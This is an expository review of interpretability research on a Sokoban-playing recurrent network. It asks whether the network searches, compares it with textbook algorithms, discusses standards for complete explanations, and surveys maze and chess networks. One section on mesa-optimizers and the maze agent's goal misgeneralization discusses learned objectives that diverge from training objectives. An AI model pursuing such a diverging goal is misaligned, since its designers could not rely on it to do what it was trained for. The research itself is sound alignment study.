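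The network has two evaluations. The critic's estimate falls as the plan gets longer, but it is used in training, not to choose moves. The network chooses between routes by path strength, which doesn't depend on length. MuZero's search, by contrast, uses predicted returns to choose the move.

### Wavefronts, value iteration and relaxation

The two research teams mainly compare the network with bidirectional search. Other textbook methods also match parts of it, and one matches the parallel growth better than bidirectional search does.

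A *wavefront* method runs breadth-first search on a grid. Each square stores the direction from which the wave arrived, and once the wave reaches the goal, those directions give the route back. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* compares this kind of method to the maze-solving network, which spreads its values with something like flood fill.

The Sokoban network resembles a wavefront search because it stores one direction per square and extends its plan by one square per convolution. Bush and colleagues call parallel planning uncommon because standard algorithms extend one node at a time. A* and Monte Carlo tree search usually do, but a wavefront search on parallel hardware extends its whole edge at once.

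The network differs from a wavefront search in several ways. A wavefront doesn't fade with distance, so it would only need more rounds for a 16×16 zig-zag level than for a 15×15 one. It doesn't have to backtrack from dead ends, because it is already exploring the alternatives. It also always finds a shortest path, whereas the network can choose a longer one.

*Value iteration* is a closer match for the way a path's strength depends on its neighbours. It computes how good every state is by passing rewards backward from the goal, repeating this update until the numbers stop changing:

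V(s) = max over moves a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to and γ is the discount. Suppose the state is just the position of one box, the only rewards are +1 for reaching the target and −0.1 per push, and the discount is 0.97. In the corridor with a box on square 2 and a target on square 8, the values on squares 7 down to 2 are 0.90, 0.77, 0.65, 0.53, 0.41 and 0.30. A route of twelve pushes would start at −0.31, so value iteration would always prefer the six-push route.

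Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) come closest to this comparison, likening the path activations to a *Q-function* and discussing where the likeness fails. A Q-function gives the expected return of taking a particular action in a particular state. An activation for "box goes down" on one square resembles a Q-function's value for one action, and the competition between directions is like choosing the action with the highest value. But the activations aren't expected returns, because they don't account for the lower return from a longer route.

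Value iteration also works only backward from the goal, while the network builds paths forward from the boxes as well. With enough updates, value iteration reaches the same answer whatever values it starts with, but the network's choice of path depends on which one connected first. If a wall disappeared, value iteration would find the new shortest route, but the agent that Bush and colleagues trained did not always do so.

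The word "equilibrium" suggests a third description, *relaxation*. A relaxation method starts with rough values everywhere and repeatedly adjusts each one to agree better with its neighbours. This explains why a plan can start out wrong and improve, and why it is spread over the board. It explains little about what the adjustments achieve. The network settles into a usable route because of its specific weights for extending, stopping and competing.

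In the 2025 version, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network implements "familiar mechanisms in alien ways". The word "familiar" fits the jobs the parts do. Someone who knows bidirectional search would correctly expect the paths to grow from both ends and the network to benefit from extra time. But they would not expect that extra time can also make the network lose a solution, or that a route can fail because it is too long for the signal to reach. Predicting those failures requires knowing the details of the weights.

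"Alien" best describes how the network uses the same weights for several functions. The extension kernels act as the transition model, determine part of the order of expansion and carry the values that make a path collapse. A programmer would normally write these functions separately and could change one without affecting the others. In the network, a larger weight extends the reach of a path but can also stop it from backtracking. However, copying a value to a neighbouring square, subtracting a competing value and keeping the strongest are all common operations in programs that work on grids.

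### Does the network search?

The answer depends partly on how planning is defined. Guez and colleagues at DeepMind defined it by behaviour, so no finding about the weights could overturn their conclusion that the network plans. The FAR.AI team objected that Guez and colleagues hadn't said precisely what they meant by planning internally.

Bush and colleagues concluded that, under their stricter definition, their agent forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them, using something like a parallel bidirectional search. Their probes and edits to the activations are good evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence for evaluation is weaker because it comes mostly from small sets of hand-made levels in which the decoded plan changes from a bad route to a better one. Relaxation could produce the same change without comparing the routes.

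They also suggest why training might have produced this kind of search. In Sokoban, boxes and targets are obvious places to start planning from, whereas in most environments it is hard to specify which states to plan backward from. They note that one of the best Sokoban programs built without deep learning also plans in both directions.

In their 2024 planning paper, revised in 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't search. Their definition of search requires a choice among competing plans, but it allows the plans to be incomplete and the network to evaluate them with heuristics or a partial model instead of exact future boards. They based their conclusion on two negative results, neither of which is strong evidence.

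Probes trained on single squares to predict the critic's output explained 41.0% to 79.2% of its variation, but inspection by eye found no signs that they were reading the values of different plans. However, the critic estimates the return of the whole game. If the network compares routes by the strength of their activations, a probe trained on the critic's output would not be expected to detect that comparison. The result is evidence against a network that computes an expected return for each rival plan, but not against other forms of selection.

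The number of thinking steps a level needed also had little relation to the number of boards A* had to expand. The team acknowledged that the network might be searching with a different heuristic. A simpler possible explanation is that it searches in parallel. On open floor, 25 squares lie within three steps of a box and 85 within six. Doubling the distance therefore more than triples the work for a search that visits one square at a time, but only doubles the number of rounds for a parallel search. Thinking time in a parallel search would probably depend more on the length of the solution than on A*'s workload, and the levels that needed more thinking steps did tend to have longer solutions.

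According to the later analysis of the weights, the network meets much of the 2024 definition, at least for a single box. It can hold two routes for a box at once until competition removes one, and it gives up a route that runs into a wall, which is a simple kind of evaluation. I would call this search among routes for a box, provided "value" can mean the strength of a path.

Neither team has demonstrated that the network searches among whole solutions, for instance by working out where two different orders for pushing the four boxes lead and keeping the better one. The network could solve most levels without such a search, by building a route for each box and changing the routes that conflict. In 2024, the FAR.AI team described this possibility as refining a plan with heuristics and noted that their other evidence fitted it as well as it fitted search.

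The June 2025 preprint presented the network as searching. Taufeeque and colleagues softened this for publication in 2026, and now write of "components of a transition model" and "similarities" to known algorithms. The softer wording describes the main experiments better, including the blocked backtracking and the choice of the longer path. Those experiments are the same in both versions, so the change doesn't reflect a failed result.

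The 2026 revision is uneven, though. The stated aim of one appendix is still to show how parts of the network correspond to all four parts of a search algorithm, but the correspondence hardly exists for states.

### Is it a mesa-optimizer?

Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term *mesa-optimizer* in 2019 for a learned system that is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The concern is that this objective may differ from the one its designers used in training.

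The FAR.AI team was early to call the network a mesa-optimizer. In their 2024 summary, Taufeeque and colleagues presented it as the clear-cut example that researchers had lacked, though they cautioned that it might not behave as a utility maximizer, a system that always chooses whatever scores highest on a fixed measure. The label is hard to reconcile with their other conclusion that the network probably doesn't search, because Hubinger's definition requires internal search.

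In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued more fully that mesa-optimizers that act as agents do exist, and they kept the claim in the 2026 version. Their evidence is the planning process and the path activations, which they interpret as a learned value function. They set aside an earlier candidate, transformers (the networks behind large language models) that fit a linear regression to the examples in their input, because they consider this hardly agentic, though it may be optimization. They also regard it as unresolved whether modern AI agents that appear to reason are optimizing a goal internally.

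The network meets the search requirement if choosing among partial routes for one box counts as search. It is harder to say whether the network explicitly represents an objective. It certainly represents where boxes should go, since several channels mark the targets and paths grow backward from them. But the preference for routes that connect a box to a target is spread over the encoder, the extension kernels and the competition between directions, and no separate part scores a finished plan by how many boxes it delivers.

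To test whether the network's goal can be changed without changing its planner, researchers could add a false target to the channels that mark targets and leave the image unchanged. The test would succeed if the agent then planned a full route to the false target and pushed a box there. The encoder would complicate the test because it starts paths from the real targets at every tick.

A network can be called a learned optimizer even if its goals are very limited. The maze-solving network's author calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but considers it of little use for studying more capable systems because it can pursue so few kinds of goals. The Sokoban network is considerably more capable and acts in an environment, but its goals also seem limited to moving boxes to targets.

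The team infers that the learned objective differs from the training objective because the path activations ignore the penalty per step. They call the difference benign, but I doubt the goals differ. A planner that wants short routes but compares them by arrival time would make the same mistakes. The critic's output does reflect the length of the plan, so the penalty isn't missing from the network.

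It would be easier to tell that the agent had a different goal if, on unfamiliar boards, it competently did something other than put boxes on targets. On the large zig-zag levels, it instead started pushing boxes toward the correct targets, but its plan ended before the boxes reached them.

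## What the explanation leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues describe their work as a partial reverse-engineering. They can explain in some detail how the network builds a route for one box. They know much less about how it decides which box to push next or how it avoids pushes that make the level unsolvable, and these decisions are much of what makes Sokoban difficult. Whether we can understand the network as a familiar algorithm depends on how much of its computation remains unexplained, and on whether a quite different algorithm would fit the explained part just as well.

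### Channels without a clear meaning

The team couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels. In their list of channels, they write that these have no clear meaning "but they are also not very useful". In the main text, they write that the activations are sometimes important and that the network seems to use them on harder levels. Both could be true of a channel that does nothing on most boards and decides the outcome on a few. The memory-erasing test doesn't show how much the unlabelled channels matter, because the 37 channels behind its 10.5% drop also include the target and next-action channels. Averaging out only the 21 unlabelled channels, on easy and on hard levels, would be more informative.

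The team is confident that the unlabelled channels affect the agent's move only through the short-term path channels, because several of those path channels predict the next move with an AUC above 99%. (AUC is the chance that a channel has a higher value on a square where the move happens than on one where it doesn't.) But a path channel could predict the move almost perfectly even if an unlabelled channel also had a small influence of its own. Even if the team is right, the unlabelled channels still help determine which routes the path channels hold, and nobody has worked out how.

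Some of the labels are doubtful too. One third-layer channel is labeled a combined path channel, but the team's informal note on it begins with "unclear". The team suggests that one of the channel's squares tracks either time or the value estimate, because the square stays negative for the first half of a game and rises steadily in the second. In a second-layer channel, the values on the outer wall climb from step to step, and removing the channel makes some solutions slightly longer. The account of path extension does not include anything that tracks time.

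The regression that the team used to check their labels gives a rough idea of how much the labels capture. With all 17 facts about the board and the future moves, its predictions had a correlation of 77% with the entity channels, 48% with the combined path channels and 40% with the unlabelled ones. The 29 combined path channels are almost half of all the path channels, yet the regression predicted them only slightly better than the channels the team couldn't interpret. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, which is about 23% for the combined path channels and about 44% for the box channels, which had a correlation of 66%.

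Taufeeque and colleagues reasonably regard these figures as lower bounds. If the network builds a route and then drops it, the route leaves activations on squares where no box ever goes, and the regression counts them as errors. A label can also be correct despite a low correlation. The next-action channel for "up" has a correlation of only 15%, although edits to the next-action channels almost always change the move. But the labels seem to predict where a channel is active much better than how strongly, and this gap matters because a path's strength helps determine whether the network keeps it.

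### Choices nobody can predict yet

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, leaves it to push another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The team can't explain how or when the network switches between boxes, and none of the channels they have explained is known to store the order in which the agent pushes the boxes.

The network also sometimes switched to a different route that was no better than the first when the team moved the player by one square or slightly altered the shape of an obstacle. The competition between directions may explain part of this, because it magnifies small leads, so a slight disturbance can reverse a near tie. But someone who knows the explanation still can't tell which disturbances will change the route without running the network, whereas they could read A*'s tie-breaking rule in its code.

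On large boards, the team also tried multiplying every weight in the network, or only the kernels of the path channels, but neither worked as well as scaling up all the kernels between hidden states. If weak path extension were the whole problem, strengthening the path channels should have been enough. The signals that stop a path at a target may also have to grow along with the path, which would fit the explanation. Or unexplained channels may contribute to long routes.

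### Four more networks

The 2025 preprint analysed a single trained network. The researchers were "fairly confident" that the results would hold for any DRC(3,3) trained on Sokoban by reward, but they couldn't prove it. They pointed out that several groups had independently trained such networks and found similar performance and a similar benefit from thinking time. This is weak evidence, because two networks can play equally well by different methods.

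The four additional networks in the 2026 version are better evidence because all of them had the same path-lengthening weights and between 28 and 36 planning channels. The automatic labelling procedure that found these channels has an F1 score of only 73.7%, but its errors would have to be very systematic to produce the same kinds of channel in every network if they weren't there.

The replication covers labels and kernels, but the team ran no interventions on the four networks, so they didn't test whether a negative value makes a path retreat or whether removing the competition leaves two routes active. The parts are there and probably do the same work, but we know what they do only in the original network. Bush and colleagues provide causal evidence for the stored plan in a separately trained network, but not for the weights that build it. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that a transformer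 or an ordinary convolutional network might learn something different.

### How to measure completeness

The most direct test of an explanation is to build a program from it and let the program play. If the program solved about as many levels as the network and made the same mistakes, the explanation would be missing little. The team apparently tried something like this, since their list of methods that didn't work well includes "explicitly coding the causal abstract graph", which means writing out the explanation as a set of variables and their effects on one another. The list also includes pruning, which deletes weights that seem unnecessary, and automated circuit discovery, in which a program searches for the connections responsible for a behaviour. They give no figures for how far these attempts fell short.

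*Causal scrubbing* keeps the network and tests the explanation by swapping activations. Lawrence Chan, Adrià Garriga-Alonso and others proposed it in 2022, before Garriga-Alonso worked on Sokoban. If an explanation implies that two inputs are equivalent for some part of the network, replacing that part's activations on one input with those from the other should hardly change performance.

The label "box goes down" probably doesn't fully describe its channel, because by the team's own account the strength of an activation matters as well as its direction. If the label were complete, we could replace the channel's value at a square with its value from any other board on which a box will leave that square downward, and the agent should play as well as before. To pass this test, the explanation would also have to state what determines the strength, which the labels capture poorly.

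*Causal abstraction* is a more general standard. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build on a condition that links a network L to an algorithm H:

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here i is a change to the network, ω(i) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables. The condition holds if translating the changed network's state gives the same result as running the changed algorithm.

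Their main example is a task with two pairs of objects, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". We then replace the activations that supposedly mean "the first pair matches" with those from an input where the first pair doesn't match. The algorithm's answer becomes "yes", because neither pair matches. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

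The Sokoban team's channel edits are a limited form of this test because the team checked only how they affected the next move. A full test would need an algorithm that predicts the result of every permitted change, including its effect on the rest of the plan several steps later.

The strictest standard for an explanation is a mathematical proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies this standard to one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Running such a network on every input always proves its accuracy, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 that would take 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Someone who understands the network can skip many of these cases, so a good explanation should give a shorter proof. The proof should also guarantee an accuracy close to the network's real one. If a network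 is right 99% of the time and the proof guarantees only 60%, the explanation probably misses something.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens proofs about its performance. The main obstacle was *structureless errors*, small deviations from the ideal pattern that follow no rule. A proof has to assume the worst about each of them, and the worst cases compound from one step to the next. This would be a much bigger obstacle for Sokoban, where a thirty-move solution passes through 270 layers of computation. An error that could grow by 1% per layer would end up about 15 times as large. Many individual extension kernels also don't follow the averaged pattern at all.

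No one has reported a causal scrubbing result, a full causal abstraction or a performance proof for the Sokoban network. Jason Gross, who was first author on the work on proofs, suggested the memory-erasing test to the team, but that test can't check the labels.

### More than one algorithm can fit

Even a complete explanation might not be the only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation within limits they set. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR, giving the same answers through different intermediate steps. One could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another could check separately for "only the first" and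 "only the second" and accept either.

The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that give the right answers on their own. They found 85 perfect ones, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They then started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each could be located. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. A researcher who stopped at the first perfect match would have reported it with no sign that anything was wrong.

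Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

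*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) has since reported the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), alternatives are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It is less clear how much the alternatives differ. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier work in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, but the circuits it studied were not interchangeable.

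Méloux and colleagues don't insist that an explanation be unique. Any explanation that lets people predict or control a network may be good enough for those purposes. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world differently and make the same predictions. But uniqueness matters to anyone who claims to have found the algorithm a network really runs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out. The paper gives an example of two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so one can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

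### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Researchers often can't find an algorithm's variables in single neurons, so they transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap values there and transform back. Most of them allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that if any reversible transformation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions.

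A flexible enough transformation can compute the algorithm itself. The proof assumes that a layer's activations differ for every input, so a transformation can identify the input from the activations, run any chosen algorithm on it and write the algorithm's intermediate values into the new coordinates. After a swap, the reverse transformation produces activations that lead to the answer the algorithm predicts. Such activations exist because the proof also assumes that each layer has some activations leading to each possible answer. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network solves the task and has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

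The last assumption turned out not to be necessary in experiments. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must name the recipient. Using a powerful transformation, they matched an algorithm for this task perfectly to models with random, untrained weights, so such a match isn't evidence of what a model learned.

The paper notes that its theorem guarantees that a suitable transformation exists, but not that the transformation will work on inputs it wasn't fitted to. When the transformation was fitted on one set of names and tested on another, the match largely disappeared.

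Geiger and colleagues base their reply on this point. They accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, which used loose definitions of computation to show that almost any physical system implements almost any program. They grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but a good explanation should also predict the system's behavior in new situations. If a child compares shapes and faces by the two-step method, we expect the child to be able to compare arrows too. An artificial transformation gives us no basis for such a prediction.

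In their reply, they describe the transformations as strikingly hard to find in practice, but this was true of only one of the three algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried on the matching task. The other two fitted almost perfectly. Restricting the search to linear transformations doesn't remove the risk entirely, either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear methods can also find spurious pathways, such as one in which the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

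### How one explanation changed

This can happen between research teams, as it did with networks trained on group multiplication. A group here is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered such networks and concluded that they represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices.

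Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached different conclusions. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into *cosets*, which are classes of equal size. For instance, the 120 rearrangements of five objects fall into five classes of 24 according to where the first object ends up. If one rearrangement moves the first object to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, the combined rearrangement moves the first object to place 5. Enough facts like this determine the combined rearrangement without any matrices.

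Two careful teams had explained the same kind of small network differently. Wu and colleagues later proposed a fuller description meant to reconcile the two explanations, and tested it by turning it into a compact proof. They couldn't obtain a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which showed that both were incomplete.

### What the weights rule out in Sokoban

The Sokoban explanation is less exposed to these problems than most, because the team had little freedom in how to read the network. They interpreted each channel directly, without fitting a transformation, and allowed only a change of sign and a shift of up to two squares in each direction. This gives 25 possible positions per channel, which is far too little flexibility to make an arbitrary algorithm fit.

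Because the weights are the same on every board, the explanation also makes predictions about boards outside the training set, as Geiger and colleagues would want. The XOR network had only four inputs, apart from random noise, so if two algorithms agreed on all four, no new input could distinguish them. In Sokoban, competing explanations can agree on small boards and differ on larger ones. For example, the failures on long zig-zag levels are evidence against a plain wavefront search.

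The weights do less to determine how to describe the algorithm as a whole. The same kernels could be described as a bidirectional search or a relaxation method, and either description would fit every weight. The team also had to choose which kernels to average before a clear pattern appeared, and another team might group them differently.

Work on group multiplication suggests a way to test this. A second team could study the same weights without seeing the labels and write its own account of the algorithm. Both teams could then predict how the network would play on new boards where the two accounts disagree.

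## Other game-playing networks

The account of path channels and extension kernels is based on one architecture playing one game, and the four extra networks differed only in their random initialization. The architecture also suits the game unusually well, because both work square by square. Networks with a different architecture, game or training might plan differently or not at all.

### A transformer that searches a tree

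*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides one of the clearest cases of a textbook algorithm in a very different network. It analyses a small transformer whose agent looks for a goal in a tree, a structure in which each node branches into several children until the branches end in leaves. At every node the agent can go down to one of the children or back up.

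The paper gives weights that make the transformer perform depth-first search, choosing at random among the branches it hasn't tried. Two *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier inputs, split the work. One lowers the scores of children the agent has already visited. The other raises the score for going up when the agent is at a leaf without the goal, and lowers it at nodes that have children.

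Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a node has three children, each visited child loses 10 points, and going up loses 5. After one visit, the children score −10, 0 and 0 and going up scores −5, so the agent tries one of the two unvisited children. Once it has visited all three, each child scores −10 and going up scores highest, so the agent backtracks.

The theorem behind this construction shows that suitable weights exist. Other weights would work too, and the researchers chose these partly because they resemble what training produces. The agent searches by moving through the environment, not within the network's activations. It walks into a branch, finds no goal and walks back out, and its history records where it has been. A Sokoban agent can't search this way because many wrong pushes can't be undone.

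*From Memories to Maps* (2025) reports a less familiar algorithm. A transformer trained on navigation tasks inspired by rodent behaviour learned to find its way around new environments using a record of its own experience there. The researchers could describe its algorithm, which was neither a standard model-free method nor a standard model-based one. When making a decision, the network retrieved memories in a pattern similar to replay in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The network was trained with a 2023 method that uses supervised examples, so the result doesn't show what reward alone produces.

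### Other networks that play Sokoban

A more direct test keeps the game and changes the network. Bush and colleagues trained two variants of the DRC for 100 million steps each. DRC(1,9), which runs a single layer nine times per move, solved 84.9% of unseen levels. DRC(9,1), which runs nine layers once, solved 94.2%. With five thinking steps, they solved an additional 0.8% and 5.3% of medium levels, respectively.

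Single-square probes could read the planned directions from both networks, the decoded plans improved during thinking steps, and edits to the plans steered both agents. In DRC(9,1), the probes worked well only in layers 6 to 8 for the boxes and layers 8 and 9 for the player. This fits the earlier observation that the network works out the boxes' routes before the player's. Edits to the boxes' routes worked better in layer 6 than in layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate in layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network settles the boxes' routes in layer 6 and that later layers only represent them.

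All three arrangements compute nine layers per move, so a path could grow equally fast in each. Growth speed can't explain why DRC(1,9) does so much worse than DRC(9,1). The number of channels might explain it, since DRC(1,9) has only 32 channels in its hidden state, while the FAR.AI network uses 59 for paths alone. Nobody has tested this, and the networks differ in other ways.

Taufeeque and colleagues examined the smaller DRC(1,1). Their box probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, predicting the next few pushes well but distant ones poorly. Extra thinking steps improved the plan in both networks, but they helped only the larger DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions. If the small network were only slow, more steps should have helped it solve those levels too. Internal representations of paths that fade with distance, or too few channels to hold a long plan, would explain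 the result better. Their DRC(1,1) also trained less stably than DeepMind's, so it may be a poor example of what the design can do.

### Two ResNets, two accounts

A ResNet has no memory between moves, so it has to build its whole plan in one pass through its layers. Both groups trained a ResNet on Sokoban and looked for a plan inside it.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
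| Blocks of layers | 24 | 9 |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2.003 billion |
| Box plan improves until | about block 10 | about block 4 |
| Player plan improves until | about block 16 | not tested |
| Edits to the plan | steer the agent | none reported |

A network without recurrence also represents future box pushes square by square, and the representation improves from layer to layer. The box plan peaks at a similar relative depth in both networks, a little over 40% of the way through.

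Bush and colleagues and the FAR.AI team (Taufeeque and colleagues) differ on how a network's layers contribute to planning. Bush and colleagues could read a plan from the 32 values that a single layer holds for a square, and they think successive layers refine the same plan. In the FAR.AI team's network, a probe reading the best single layer had an F1 score of only 63.9%, while one reading all the layers together, with 1,024 values per square, reached 84.5%. The FAR.AI team infers that different layers compute different parts of the plan. The two groups' scores aren't directly comparable, since they used different levels and different scoring. Each description could also be right for its own network, since the networks differ in size and had very different amounts of training.

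The groups also have different evidence that the network uses its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the ResNet's plan as causal, but their experiments on it measure only prediction. Bush and colleagues edited the plan and found that edits worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. They suggest that the first block forms a rough plan that later blocks refine. An early edit also gives the remaining blocks time to adjust the rest of the plan to the edit.

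Bush and colleagues also saw signs of bidirectional search in the ResNet. Their evidence is pictures of four levels, and in two of them the network hadn't found a successful plan by the tenth block. The DRC can apply the same extension kernel at every tick, but each ResNet block has its own weights, so a ResNet would have to learn path extension many times over. No one has examined the weights to see whether it did. The ResNet results are therefore much stronger evidence for the map of arrows than for how the network builds it.

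### A shorter plan in Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues also trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan. The agent walks through a 13×13 maze and eats food while ghosts use A* to chase it. Eating a power pill makes the ghosts flee for 20 turns, during which the agent can eat them. The agent receives a reward of 1 for eating food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost.

The probe for the direction from which the player will next enter each square, which had worked in Sokoban, found little here. Probes did better when they had to predict only the next 16 steps. A probe that read a single square could predict whether the agent would step there in that time, and adding the neighbouring squares barely helped. Adding them did help a lot in predicting the direction of the step. The team couldn't tell whether the network stores only which squares the agent will visit or also stores directions, spread over several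 squares. If it stores only the squares, its plan contains less information than the one in Sokoban.

The decoded plans looked different too. In Sokoban, the map covers the rest of the game. In Mini PacMan, the agent often seemed to plan a path of no fixed length to something nearby, such as a pill or a ghost it could eat. It also changed large parts of its plans and appeared to consider several at once.

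The difference makes sense because a Sokoban board changes only when the player acts, while the ghosts move by themselves and would soon make a long plan useless. But the team calls these results very preliminary. They didn't edit the network, so we don't know whether the agent acts on the decoded paths. The kind of plan probably depends on the game, and someone who looked only for the Sokoban kind would have missed this one.

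### A goal that researchers can move

Researchers had earlier found an interpretable representation of the goal in a model-free network, but not a planning algorithm. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) examines a convolutional network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained by reward to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 area at the top right. When it was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, a failure called *goal misgeneralization*.

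Three distances in the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would go to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of them, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the square where the two routes part, mattered even when Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps the agent would have to walk. A planner that compared routes would use the walking distance, so the straight-line effect suggests that nearby cheese attracts the agent in a more direct, visual way.

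The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid. The team found eleven that were active where the cheese was. To test whether these channels track the cheese, the team replaced their activations with those from a different maze, the kind of swap used in causal scrubbing. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the deciding square in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly through the cheese's position, but they also carry something else, since the swap changed some moves even when the position was the same.

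They then set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5, at a position of their choice. This often sent the agent to that part of the maze, although they had changed only one of the 32,768 activations in the layer. To measure the effect, they averaged the probabilities of the moves on the path to a chosen square:

p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13×13 mazes, p averaged 0.647 when the researchers edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Because the probabilities multiply, the second edit doubles the chance of walking a ten-step path without a detour, from 1.3% to 2.6%, if p is the same at every step. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find. The agent was hardest to steer to squares far from its usual route to the top-right corner.

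The edit to channel 55 closely resembles the false-target test that no one has yet run on the Sokoban network. It shows that the network represents a goal and that changing this representation redirects the agent, but not how the agent reaches the goal. The channels mark where the cheese is, not a route through the maze. The network must have some way to turn a position into a sequence of moves, but Mini and colleagues didn't identify it, so there is no algorithm to compare with a textbook one.

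The recurrent maze network, by contrast, appears to use a complete algorithm, dead-end filling, but the evidence is weaker and the network was trained on labelled solutions instead of reward. During training, the computation stopped after a random number of rounds, so the network needed a usable answer at any time, which favours a method that reaches one quickly. The researcher learned only afterwards that the procedure had a name, so a known algorithm is less likely to have influenced the interpretation of the output images.

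Research on transformers that solve mazes has mostly found internal maps of the maze. According to *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Nolte and colleagues found in 2024 that such transformers store which squares connect to each other and have attention heads that follow these connections. Spies and colleagues found that the stored map affects the network's output. Like the cheese channels, such a map is information an algorithm could use, but it isn't itself a procedure for finding the way.

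### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Its network normally guides a Monte Carlo tree search, but researchers have studied the part that proposes moves, the *policy network*, by itself. It is a transformer with about 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the FAR.AI network, and it takes each square of the board as one position in its input. Without search, it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

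Leela's network learned from the results of explicit search. For each position in its training games, a search program explored possible continuations, and training pushed the network's move probabilities toward the share of visits the search gave each move. The network never saw the steps of the search, so it had to learn its own way of reproducing the results. This training signal is much richer than the reward in Sokoban because it includes a rating of every move in each position. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore evidence about what networks can learn, but only indirect evidence about what they can learn from reward alone.

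Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. In each puzzle, the player has one winning move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board and measured the drop in the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)). In layer 10, doing this on the square where the follow-up move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares lowered them by only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

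They also found an attention head that often carries information from the square of the future move to the square of the current one. Setting one of its values to zero, out of about 1.5 million such values in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

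These results leave little doubt that the network represents future moves and uses them. But the team didn't claim to know the algorithm, and they studied only the best line of play in each puzzle. They also chose puzzles in which look-ahead was especially likely, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this work. The network carried some information about the seventh move of a sequence, counting both players' moves, though probes read it with low accuracy. In a set of 609 puzzles, Cruz altered squares that mattered for one promising line, and the network often switched to another. A network that weighs several lines, as a search does, would be expected to switch, but so would one that scores each possible first move separately, without comparing lines. The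 mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to, and much less in other patterns. This looks more like a collection of related tricks than the extension kernels in Sokoban, which apply the same rule on every square.

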